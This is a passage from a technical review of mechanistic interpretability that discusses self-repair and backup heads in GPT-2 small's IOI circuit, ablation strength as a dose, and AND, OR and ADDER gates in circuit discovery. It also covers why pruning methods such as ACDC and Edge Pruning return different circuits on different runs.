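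Removing a component tends to shorten the stream because components that predict the same token write in similar directions, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda tested this in one late head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found that $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of tokens under resample ablation (substituting the head's output on other text), 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The amount of self-repair observed therefore depends partly on the type of ablation. Across their experiments, they estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

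In the IOI circuit, normalisation seems to explain less of the backups' behaviour. Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their intact values and measured how much more the output depended on each backup after the name movers were removed. On average, about 81% of this increase remained.

### Components that stop opposing the answer

Self-repair can also come from components that reduce the logit difference. Suppose the name movers add 2 to the logit difference and a later head subtracts 40% of whatever they add. Removing the name movers takes away the 2 but also the later head's subtraction of 0.8, so the net loss is 1.2. The formula above gives a self-repair of 0.8, even though no component has taken over any part of the name movers' function.

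Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 small is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall and colleagues, whose work Rushing and Nanda cite as a partial explanation of the backup behaviour, found that the head suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting, which they named copy suppression. When the name movers promote "Mary", head 10.7 suppresses "Mary", and when they stop, it has much less to suppress. This probably accounts for part of the change that Gong and colleagues measured in the "other 133 heads". When they ranked heads by how much their direct contribution increased after the name movers were removed, head 10.7 repeatedly came near the top.

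The late MLP layers in Chinchilla follow the same pattern: they oppose the top answer, and do so less when an attention layer stops promoting it. Rushing and Nanda traced such effects to small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier component wrote. They call this erasure, and they call the recovery after an ablation anti-erasure. Different neurons are responsible on different prompts, which may partly explain why the overall amount of repair is so irregular.

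### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this explanation to self-repair in general. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the ablated component, and that ablation only makes the response visible. An ordinary ablation cannot test this because it only compares the model with and without the component. A component that switches on after damage and one that responds in proportion to its input could produce identical results. To distinguish them, the researchers varied the strength of the intervention.

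The researchers mainly test whether models can judge a statement as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted, and the metric is the logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. In instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement reduces the metric by 53% to 57%.

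Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, the activation at dose $\lambda$ is

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about the verdict, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the dose that corresponds to any replacement value $v$:

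$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

This formula shows how uneven ordinary ablations are. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. Zero ablation then gives $\lambda = -2$. It pushes the neuron past its value for a false statement, to twice that value's distance from the midpoint, rather than just removing the evidence that the statement is true. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference set is balanced. However, the dose can be large when a pair's contrast is small, and it reached 5.1 in magnitude in these models. Resample ablation from a balanced set of true and false statements either leaves the neuron close to its normal value or nearly inverts its signal, depending on which statement supplies the replacement.

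The researchers then measured how later units respond. A unit is a neuron or a similar element that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream with varying strength. They set the core to a chosen dose, replaced the later unit's activation with its value on the partner statement (with the partner's core at the mirror-image dose), and recorded how much of the metric this removed. This amount, $E$, is the unit's contribution, which is positive if the unit pushes the model toward the right verdict and negative if it pushes the model away from it.

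If a unit switched on only after damage, $E$ would stay flat as the dose fell and then begin to rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found a roughly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes independently of the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit with a positive slope passes on the core's signal, and the paper calls it a relay. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes less to the right verdict as the core's signal gets stronger. For example, one neuron in the last layer of the Qwen model has a fitted $\text{own}$ of about −1.8 and a slope of −1.16. On the fitted line, its contribution is about −2.9 in the intact model, −1.8 with the core neutral and −0.6 with the core inverted. A researcher who compared only the first two states would see its contribution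 rise by 1.16 logits and might call that repair.

### How well the law holds

The researchers tested 81 units downstream of the core, and 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The abstract describes all 68 as following the law, but the test checked only their slopes, not whether their responses were linear.

The researchers separately tested whether the response was linear by fitting each line to the doses 1, 0 and −1, then running the experiment at ½ and −½. The lines explained from 65% of the variance at these new doses (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama). Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, any reasonably smooth curve should predict them well. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had only about a sixth of the line's squared error. The response therefore bends, but only slightly, since adding a quadratic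 term barely changed the slopes. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

The sample also limits the conclusions. The researchers chose units whose output vectors strongly raise or lower words such as "true", "false" or "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of how common each type is in the network. They selected the units from the weights before running any doses, which rules out choosing units because they fit the pattern. All four models also perform the same task, with a verdict read from a single token. The models show the same kind of response before instruction tuning.

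Units whose input weights align more closely with the core's output vector tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the slope reflects a connection already present in the trained network. However, the alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, and it does not predict whether a unit will be a counterweight or a relay.

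Normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked in these experiments. Rushing and Nanda estimated 30%, but the two results are compatible because deleting a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its partner's does not necessarily do so.

### The law applied to the IOI circuit

For a second test, Ahmad and colleagues used a circuit that other researchers had mapped. They dosed the two name movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, 9.6 and 9.9, using pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. They then measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, the only circuit heads that the change could reach. To pass this test, a head needed a nonzero slope and a response without strong curvature. Seven of the ten passed, and all seven were counterweights.

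Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by a backup name mover at −0.13. If the seven slopes are summed, ignoring any interaction among the heads, head 10.7 accounts for about 70% of the total response. The other six include the third name mover, 10.0, so even a head from the primary group contributes more when the other two name movers are weakened. Ahmad and colleagues list the remaining five as backups, though one of them, 11.6, is not among the eight documented backups that Gong and colleagues use.

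The other negative name mover, 11.10, failed because its response curved. It receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7, which was free to change during the experiment. When the researchers controlled 10.7 together with the two name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. Head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached 11.10, so the heads that compensate for the name movers also compensate for each other.

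Among the ten heads, the steepness of the slope correlates at 0.82 with the alignment between the name movers' output and the head's query weights, which help determine where the head attends. The key and value weights show no such correlation. The name movers therefore seem to affect later heads mainly by changing which tokens those heads attend to, though evidence from only ten heads is suggestive at best.

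### Dormant spare or standing response

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of an opposition that already exists in the intact model. Gong and colleagues instead describe the backups as dormant components that an ablation activates, but their own data support part of Ahmad and colleagues' account. In the intact model, the eight backups already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, or 22% of it, so as a group they are not dormant. Gong and colleagues also scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of 25% and measured the average damage from removing one backup at each step. The damage rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, whereas a backup that switches on once the name movers are weakened past some point should produce a jump. Averaging over eight heads could hide jumps at different points, but these results do not suggest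 that the backups switch on together.

The word "opposition" fits head 10.7 better than it fits the backups. Head 10.7 pushes against the right name, and does so less when the name movers are ablated. The backups as a group support the right name before and after the ablation, and their negative slopes mean only that they support it less while the name movers are active. Their contribution rises to 1.68, whereas a component that only stopped opposing the name could not rise above zero. The backups therefore replace part of the name movers' lost contribution, even if the connection that makes them do so was there from the start.

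For circuit discovery, it makes little difference whether the response is gradual or sudden. Let $N$ be the damage the name movers' removal would cause if the backups did not respond. Removing the backups costs $B$ while the name movers are present and $B + G$ once they are gone, so $G$ is the growth in their importance. Removing the name movers alone then costs $N - G$, removing the backups alone costs $B$ and removing both costs $N + B$. The interaction term is

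$$(N + B) - (N - G) - B = G.$$

Gong and colleagues measured $B$ as 0.30 and $B + G$ as 1.02. The result would be the same if the backups had switched on abruptly. Either way, a circuit without the backups would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

The noise that Rushing and Nanda observed might also fit the dose account, since the dose varies from one resample ablation to the next. But Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on ordinary text, where a head's contribution need not lie along a single contrast such as true versus false. Their claim to have found one explanation for self-repair therefore goes well beyond the two tasks they tested.

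Two of the eight documented backups do not fit either account. They are in layer 9, the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so these backups receive nothing from the name movers and cannot change their output when the name movers are removed. The backups' direct contribution can grow only through normalisation.

Head 10.6 is a harder case. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Removing them can change its output only through the two name movers in layer 9, since the third is in the same layer as 10.6. Yet when Ahmad and colleagues varied those same two heads, the slope for 10.6 was −0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that zero ablation deletes everything the name movers write,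 while the dose changes only the part that differs between the two names, and head 10.6 may respond to the rest. The studies also measured different quantities, since Gong and colleagues measured the direct contribution and Ahmad and colleagues measured the total effect. The result also depends on how the replacement values are computed. When Ahmad and colleagues computed them as they had in the true/false experiments, all ten heads passed, including 10.6. They acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out a genuine spare, meaning a component that barely responds in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

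## AND, OR and ADDER gates

The name movers and their backups can partly replace each other, while the two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition are both necessary. Chen and colleagues describe such relations with terms from digital electronics. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, and in an AND gate, every input is necessary. In their third type, the ADDER gate, the effects of the inputs add up.

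The OR gate came first, in a toy transformer that Conmy and colleagues built with two attention heads feeding the gate. They found that the discovery methods of the time missed one of the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda then compared OR gates with AND gates and pointed out that, when inputs are patched one at a time, noising misses the inputs to OR gates and denoising misses the inputs to AND gates. They expected AND structures in real transformers where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads work in parallel. Chen and colleagues added the ADDER gate and used the three gates to work out which edges a circuit needs to be faithful or complete.

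### Definitions

A gate consists of a receiver node $B$ and the edges that reach it from sender nodes $A_1, A_2, \ldots$

- In an AND gate, $B = A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \ldots$, and $B$ affects the output only if every edge is intact.
- In an OR gate, $B = A_1 \vee A_2 \vee \ldots$, and $B$ keeps its effect as long as one edge is intact.
- In an ADDER gate, $B = A_1 + A_2 + \ldots$, and each edge that goes takes its own share of the effect with it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which reuses the definitions, puts it the other way round: $B$ reaches its maximal effect only with all its senders in place.

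AND and OR gates need at least two senders, but an ADDER gate can have just one. With one sender, the three definitions coincide because cutting the only edge removes the effect under all three. Every single-sender link in a chain therefore counts as an ADDER gate, so a large number of ADDER edges in a circuit is weak evidence that many contributions are summed.

Chen and colleagues also simplify the analysis by assuming that each receiver affects the output directly, with no further gates in between. This assumption matters for one of their results below.

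### The toy model

To test the definitions, Chen and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with two heads that output constants. Both constants are 1 for the AND and OR gates, and they are 1 and 1.5 for the ADDER gate. Ablating a head's edge replaces its constant with 0. The receiver takes the sum $x$ of what arrives and applies a rule built from the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$:

| Gate | Rule | Both inputs | Only $A_1$ | Only $A_2$ | Neither |
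|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AND | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Single-edge noising starts in the "both inputs" column and removes one input. The AND gate's output drops from 1 to 0 and the ADDER gate's falls by 1 or 1.5, so noising detects their edges. The OR gate's output stays at 1 whichever input is removed, so each of its edges looks irrelevant.

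Denoising starts in the "neither" column and restores one input. The OR gate's output rises from 0 to 1 and the ADDER gate's rises by 1 or 1.5, but the AND gate's stays at 0 because its other input is still missing. Denoising therefore detects OR and ADDER edges but misses AND edges, which Chen and colleagues state as their first corollary. The corollary concerns tests of one edge at a time, and an algorithm that removes edges in sequence can still find part of an OR gate.

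The rule for the AND gate works only for two inputs. With three inputs of 1, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives 2 when all are present, 1 when two are present and 0 after that. The first two removals cost 1 each, as in an ADDER gate, and the third costs nothing. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which builds logic circuits out of ReLU units, gives the general form for $k$ inputs of 0 or 1:

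$$A_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge A_k = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i - (k-1)\Big).$$

The type of gate thus depends on how a unit's bias compares with the number and strength of its active inputs. Training does not particularly favor the exact bias that makes a clean AND gate, and intermediate values produce a mixture of gate types.

### Interaction terms

Under noising, the interaction term compares the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages, as before. Under denoising, it is the gain from restoring both inputs minus the sum of the separate gains. The toy model gives:

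| Gate | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---:|---:|
| AND | $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$ | $1 - (0 + 0) = +1$ |
| OR | $1 - (0 + 0) = +1$ | $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$ |
| ADDER | $2.5 - (1 + 1.5) = 0$ | $2.5 - (1 + 1.5) = 0$ |

The signs swap for any two-input response, whatever its shape. Write $f_{11}$ for the output with both inputs, $f_{10}$ and $f_{01}$ for the output with one, and $f_{00}$ for the output with neither. Then

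$$I_{\text{noising}} = f_{10} + f_{01} - f_{11} - f_{00} = -I_{\text{denoising}}.$$

In a language model, the two terms may not mirror each other so exactly, because noising measures the pair with the rest of the model in its clean state, while denoising measures the same pair with the rest in its corrupted state.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, arrive at the same asymmetry from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For a single component, they prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. In the toy model, where $A_2$ plays the part of the bypass, this single-component interaction for $A_1$ is

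$$\text{INT} = (f_{11} - f_{01}) - (f_{10} - f_{00}).$$

This interaction equals $1 - 0 = +1$ for the AND gate and $0 - 1 = -1$ for the OR gate. The signs in the noising column above are reversed, although both quantities are called "interaction". Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the noising column's convention when they ablate two components together.

They also show what the interaction measures geometrically. Let $\delta_M$ be the change that the corrupted prompt makes to the component's output and $\delta_B$ the change it makes to the bypass. Then

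$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the metric as a function of the residual stream, over the region between the clean and corrupted states. If the downstream computation is a straight line (or a plane) over that region, the interaction is zero and every pair of contributions adds. The toy rules fit this picture. $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ bends upwards at 1, which gives an AND gate, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ bends downwards at 1, which gives an OR gate, and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is straight for positive inputs.

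INT involves the product of two changes, so it shrinks faster than the separate effects as the clean and corrupted prompts become more similar. A researcher who chooses very similar prompts will therefore tend to find ADDER gates.

The rule that a positive sign means OR and a negative sign means AND fails for more than two inputs. The joint damage from removing three inputs is the sum of the three single damages, the three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction, which is the remainder. In that order, the terms are $0 + 0 + 1$ for a three-input OR gate and $3 - 3 + 1$ for a three-input AND gate. The three-way term is +1 in both cases, so distinguishing the gates also requires the lower-order terms.

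### The smallest circuits that pass each test

The minimum number of edges a circuit needs from each gate follows from the toy table. A faithful circuit must match the model when every edge outside the circuit is corrupted. With a missing edge, an AND gate outputs 0 and an ADDER gate outputs too little, so the circuit needs all the edges of both. An OR gate produces its full output from a single edge, so the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one.

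The removal test, in which the model should fail without the circuit, reverses the roles of AND and OR. Removing one edge of an AND gate turns off the receiver, so the circuit needs to include only one of them. An OR gate keeps working until all its edges are removed, so the circuit must include every one. An ADDER gate loses its whole effect only when all its edges are removed.

Chen and colleagues present these two results as their second corollary, using "completeness" for success on the removal test. Wang and colleagues' older definition gives a different answer, because the knockouts under which it compares circuit and model include the knockout of nothing at all. Suppose a circuit contains only $A_1 \to B$ from an AND gate. With nothing knocked out, the circuit outputs 0 and the model outputs 1, so the incompleteness score is already 1. The same half-gate passes the removal test perfectly.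 Under the older definition, the circuit therefore needs every edge of all three gates:

| Test | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | all | one | all |
| Removal test | one | all | all |
| Wang and colleagues' completeness | all | all | all |

A circuit that passes both faithfulness and the removal test with no tolerance for error also contains every edge, so the two newer criteria together require the same edges as the older one. If a circuit is optimised for only one of them, it can keep any one input edge of each OR gate or each AND gate, depending on the criterion, so several equally small circuits will pass.

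The removal row holds for isolated gates but not for gates in a chain. Chen and colleagues illustrate their corollary with a small network in which $B_1 = A_1 \wedge A_2$, $B_2 = A_3 \vee A_4$ and $C = B_1 + B_2$, with only $C$ connected to the output. Cutting the two edges into $C$ brings the output to zero, so the smallest circuit that passes the removal test has only those two edges and leaves out the AND and OR gates. Their rule instead gives five of the six edges: one from the AND gate, two from the OR gate and the two that enter $C$. The assumption that every receiver affects the output directly rules out this case, but most components of a transformer act at least partly through later ones. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test with only a few edges near the output. The faithful circuit cannot be reduced in this way, because $C$ needs working inputs from $B_1$ and $B_2$, which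 need working inputs of their own.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long struggled with OR gates under another name. In the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event $E$ depends on $C$ if $E$ happens when $C$ does and would not have happened without it. Ablation applies this idea directly to a network. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have taken on the theory's known problems along with its benefits.

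In a classic example of redundant causes, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by the counterfactual test neither rock caused the break. This is called overdetermination, and the same thing happens when a researcher noises the two edges of an OR gate one at a time.

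An OR gate could arise in a network when either of two neurons can bring a third close to its maximum activation, so that adding the other has almost no effect. The two neurons need not have the same function. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a neuron that predicts the names of countries. The two would look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts full of both kinds of term, but more varied prompts would reveal their different functions.

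In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The terms vary across the literature. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that in standard usage an overdetermining cause is any cause that was not necessary for its effect, which would cover Suzy's rock in both stories.

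Preemption and simultaneous overdetermination both produce the OR row of the toy table, so checking whether the bottle still breaks after each removal cannot distinguish them. We also have to check whether the second cause changes when the first is removed. The backup name movers do change as a group, because their direct contribution to the logit difference triples, so preemption describes them better.

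Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination. Once researchers have found a primary component, they can ablate it and look for others that have become important. Overdetermination gives them no such starting point, because no single ablation has an effect. He adds that simple ablation would find the preempting component, but this holds only if the backup is imperfect. If Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle just as thoroughly, removing Suzy's doesn't change the outcome. Single-component tests can detect name movers because self-repair is partial. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that the Hydra effect compensates for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution, and they consider the remaining 30% usually large enough to notice.

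Preemption also raises a problem for defining gates by edges. A backup can respond to the loss of a primary component only if it receives that component's output. When a researcher ablates the whole component, the backup receives the substitute activation and adjusts. When the researcher ablates only the edge from the primary to the final output, the backup still receives the clean activation and behaves as before, apart from any rescaling by normalisation. The same pair can therefore behave like an OR gate under component ablation and more like an ADDER gate under edge ablation. Most evidence on backup heads comes from ablating whole heads, so it does not directly show that the edges from those heads to the output form an OR gate.

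Mueller was cautious about how common strict redundancy is. In 2024 he knew of clear cases of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination. He thought that when several components contribute to the same result, their effects will often add, so that each effect is measurable. Most OR gates would then be only partially redundant, and a search with a low enough threshold would find their inputs. But because circuit discovery uses thresholds, it is still likely to omit a component whose effect is small while its partner is active. Mueller also doubts that such omissions are harmless, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search would then systematically miss those kinds.

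### Interactions measured in the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured noising and denoising effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt contained three different names. If the toy analysis carries over, heads in OR-like structures should matter much more under denoising than under noising, and the reverse should hold for heads in AND-like structures.

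Name mover 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of any head. Patching its clean activation into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank 4–12 under denoising but 15–128 under noising.

The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the reverse. These nine heads signal that a name has occurred before, which helps only if later heads act on it. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, a cutoff that matches the number of heads in the IOI circuit. Denoising ranks only one of them that high, induction head 5.5, which is 19th with an effect of 0.020. A circuit based on either ranking alone would leave out heads that Wang and colleagues found to be part of the mechanism.

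Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated each of the four S-inhibition heads together with each of these nine earlier heads. All 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. The negative sign fits Heimersheim and Nanda's use of AND for a later head that depends on an earlier one.

A negative interaction does not establish an AND gate in Chen and colleagues' sense, because a simple chain also produces one. If $A$ feeds $B$ and $B$ feeds the output, then removing $A$, $B$ or both has the same effect on the output. In their scheme, this chain contains two ADDER gates with one sender each. Denoising distinguishes the two structures, because restoring $A$ in a pure chain also restores $B$ and the output, whereas restoring only one input of an AND gate has no effect.

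For the backups, the two kinds of measurement disagree. Three of the four that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have the single-head scores typical of an OR gate, and one would expect them to matter more once the name movers are gone. They do not. Their interaction with the name movers as a group is at most 0.02 in either direction. Other backups do gain importance:

| Backup head | Cost of noising it, name movers intact | Cost with name movers ablated | Interaction term |
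|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |

Heads 10.6 and 11.9 also gain, by 0.10 and 0.07. A single-head score compares a head with the rest of the model, so it can show that something overlaps with the head's contribution, but not what that something is. Head 11.2 works against the right answer in the intact model and supports it after the ablation, unlike a redundant input to an OR gate, which should have no effect until its partner is removed.

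### Positive and negative signs without gates

Two components can interact positively even if neither can replace the other. Negative name mover 10.7 suppresses the name that the model currently favours. Noising it raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 once S-inhibition head 8.6 has been ablated, because the model's preference for the right name is then weaker and there is less to suppress. The interaction is therefore +0.63, positive as it would be for an OR gate, even though head 8.6 helps produce the right answer and head 10.7 opposes it.

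Negative interactions can also come from parts that are not jointly necessary. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowers it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The interaction is −2.52, which has the same sign as an AND gate's. However, removing the second input of an AND gate should make no difference once the first is gone, whereas here removing the other heads after the circuit restores 1.08 of the logit difference. These heads push the output towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when it is ablated.

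*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small example of the difficulty. Its output is the exclusive-or of five signals, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Two of the signals are copies of the same input, so they cancel. When that input is 1, setting either copy to 0 makes the output wrong, but setting both to 0 leaves it correct. If a wrong output counts as a damage of 1, removing either copy alone does a damage of 1 and removing both does 0, so the interaction is −2.

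No AND, OR or ADDER gate can do this, because removing another input never helps in any of the three (as long as an ADDER's contributions are positive). Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of these gates, but this cannot be true without some way to represent inputs that oppose or cancel each other. GPT-2 small clearly has such inputs.

### What a gate label depends on

Even for parts that all support the right answer, the label depends on the metric, as it did for the divisibility classifier. Suppose two components each add 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", nothing else affects it, and the model chooses only between these names. The logit difference is 2 with both components, 1 with one and 0 with neither, when the model can only guess. Four common metrics give four different interactions:

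| Metric | Damage from removing one | Damage from removing both | Interaction term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logit difference | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.15 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| KL divergence | 0.07 | 0.33 | +0.19 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

The components form an ADDER gate when measured by logit difference, but an OR gate when measured by accuracy, since either one alone keeps the answer right. KL divergence falls in between because, close to its minimum, it grows with the square of the change. Removing two equal contributions shifts the prediction twice as far as removing one, so it increases KL divergence by about four times as much. Chen and colleagues use KL divergence to compare removing one edge with removing two, so some of what looks like redundancy in these comparisons may come from the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference for exploratory work,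 partly because components write additively to the residual stream and the metric preserves that sum, apart from normalisation.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank the heads of GPT-2 small, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted IOI prompts swapped the two names, so most heads looked like inputs to ADDER gates. With three different names, it dropped to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. For subject–verb agreement, where the corruption changes one word from singular to plural or the reverse, it was 0.996.

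The swap leaves one name repeated, so the signal from the heads that detect repetition stays the same. Noising then places none of the four induction heads in the top 26, not even head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three different names. A gate can therefore disappear from the results without any change to the model, because the prompts do not vary the information that one of its inputs carries.

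Artificial test cases may also misrepresent how common gates are. Researchers often test discovery methods on Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from programs, so the true circuit is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the single-component interaction was zero throughout in 99 of 129 such programs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and the effects of separate variables mostly add. A method that cannot detect OR gates could score well on many of these programs.

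Real contributions are also graded, while AND and OR describe all-or-nothing behaviour. Dividing a pair's interaction under noising by its joint damage gives 1 for an OR gate, 0 for an ADDER gate and −1 for an AND gate. In Gong and colleagues' ablations, the name movers and the eight backups have an interaction of 0.72 and a joint damage of 1.30. The ratio is 0.55, about halfway between an ADDER and an OR gate, so neither label describes the pair well.

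The response to partial ablation is also evidence against a strict OR gate. If the inputs were simply on or off, a backup would matter only once the primary switched off, but the dose experiments showed a nearly linear response. The toy OR gate can also produce a linear response, because when $A_1$ is scaled down from 1 to $s$, removing $A_2$ lowers the output by $1 - s$. If $A_1$ started at 2, however, removing $A_2$ would have no effect until $A_1$ had fallen by half. Both versions of the gate predict that removing $A_2$ has no effect while $A_1$ is intact. In Gong and colleagues' data, removing one backup while the name movers are at full strength already has nearly half the effect it has once they are gone.

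Researchers who want to edit a model may have good reasons to ignore these gradations. *CLUE* (2025), a method for making a language model forget chosen information while keeping the rest, starts from the same three gates but relabels the ADDER gates. They become OR gates in the circuit for what the model should forget and AND gates in the circuit for what it should retain. This makes sense as a safety margin, because silencing an OR gate requires cutting every edge and preserving an AND gate requires keeping every edge. But the labels then depend on what the editor has to do to the edges, so the same additive computation can receive either one.

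## Why pruning returns different circuits on different runs

The smallest faithful circuit keeps only one branch of each OR gate, and a pruning method can keep any branch, so two runs on the same model can return different circuits. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the variation between discovered circuits to differences in which branch is kept. But circuits also change for reasons unrelated to redundancy, such as a small sample of prompts. The amount of variation between runs gives some indication of the cause.

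### One OR gate under four methods

In the toy OR gate, each of the two heads sends a 1, and the output stays at 1 unless their sum falls below 1. ACDC tests the edges one after the other:

1. It removes $A_1 \to B$. The sum falls from 2 to 1 and the output stays at 1, so the removal becomes permanent.
2. It removes $A_2 \to B$. The sum falls from 1 to 0 and the output falls to 0, so ACDC puts the edge back.

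The circuit then contains only $A_2$. If ACDC visited the branches in the opposite order, the circuit would contain only $A_1$. In a gate with more than two branches, ACDC keeps the last one it visits.

If the redundancy is only partial, the result also depends on the threshold. In Gong and colleagues' ablations of the IOI circuit, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, and removing both reduced it by 1.30. A greedy search that treated each group as a single unit and used a threshold of 0.5 would discard whichever group it tested first and keep the other, because removing the second group would reduce the logit difference by at least another 1.00. With a threshold below 0.28, it would keep both groups, whichever it tested first.

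Edge Pruning's learned masks depend on their starting values instead. During training, Bhaskar and colleagues draw each mask at random from a distribution that often produces exactly 0 or 1, and gradient descent adjusts the distribution. A simplified version shows what happens to an OR gate. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the independent probabilities that the two edges are on, and let each edge carry a sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The gate fails only when both edges are off, so the loss and its slope are

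$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + \lambda(p_1+p_2), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_1} = \lambda - (1-p_2).$$

The more reliably the second edge is on, the less reason there is to keep the first. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a start at $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.7$, the slope is −0.1 for $p_1$ and +0.1 for $p_2$. Gradient descent therefore raises $p_1$ and lowers $p_2$. Each change makes the other slope steeper, so this continues until only the first edge remains. If the two probabilities start out equal, they move together to 0.8, where the slopes are zero but the balance is unstable, so the random draws determine which edge survives.

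Researchers can also choose the masks' starting values. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) filters the edges with EAP and then uses the EAP scores to set Edge Pruning's initial masks. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this cut the running time from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds with almost no change in KL divergence. A fixed start should also make repeated runs more alike, but it adds no incentive to keep the second branch of an OR gate.

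EAP handles OR gates badly because its scores depend on the slope of the metric in the clean run. In that run the two inputs sum to 2, where the OR function is flat, so both edges score zero and EAP discards them on every run, whatever the seed or search order. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that ACDC and Edge Pruning varied much more than EAP over 30 random seeds. A method can therefore return nearly the same circuit each time because it keeps missing the same pathways.

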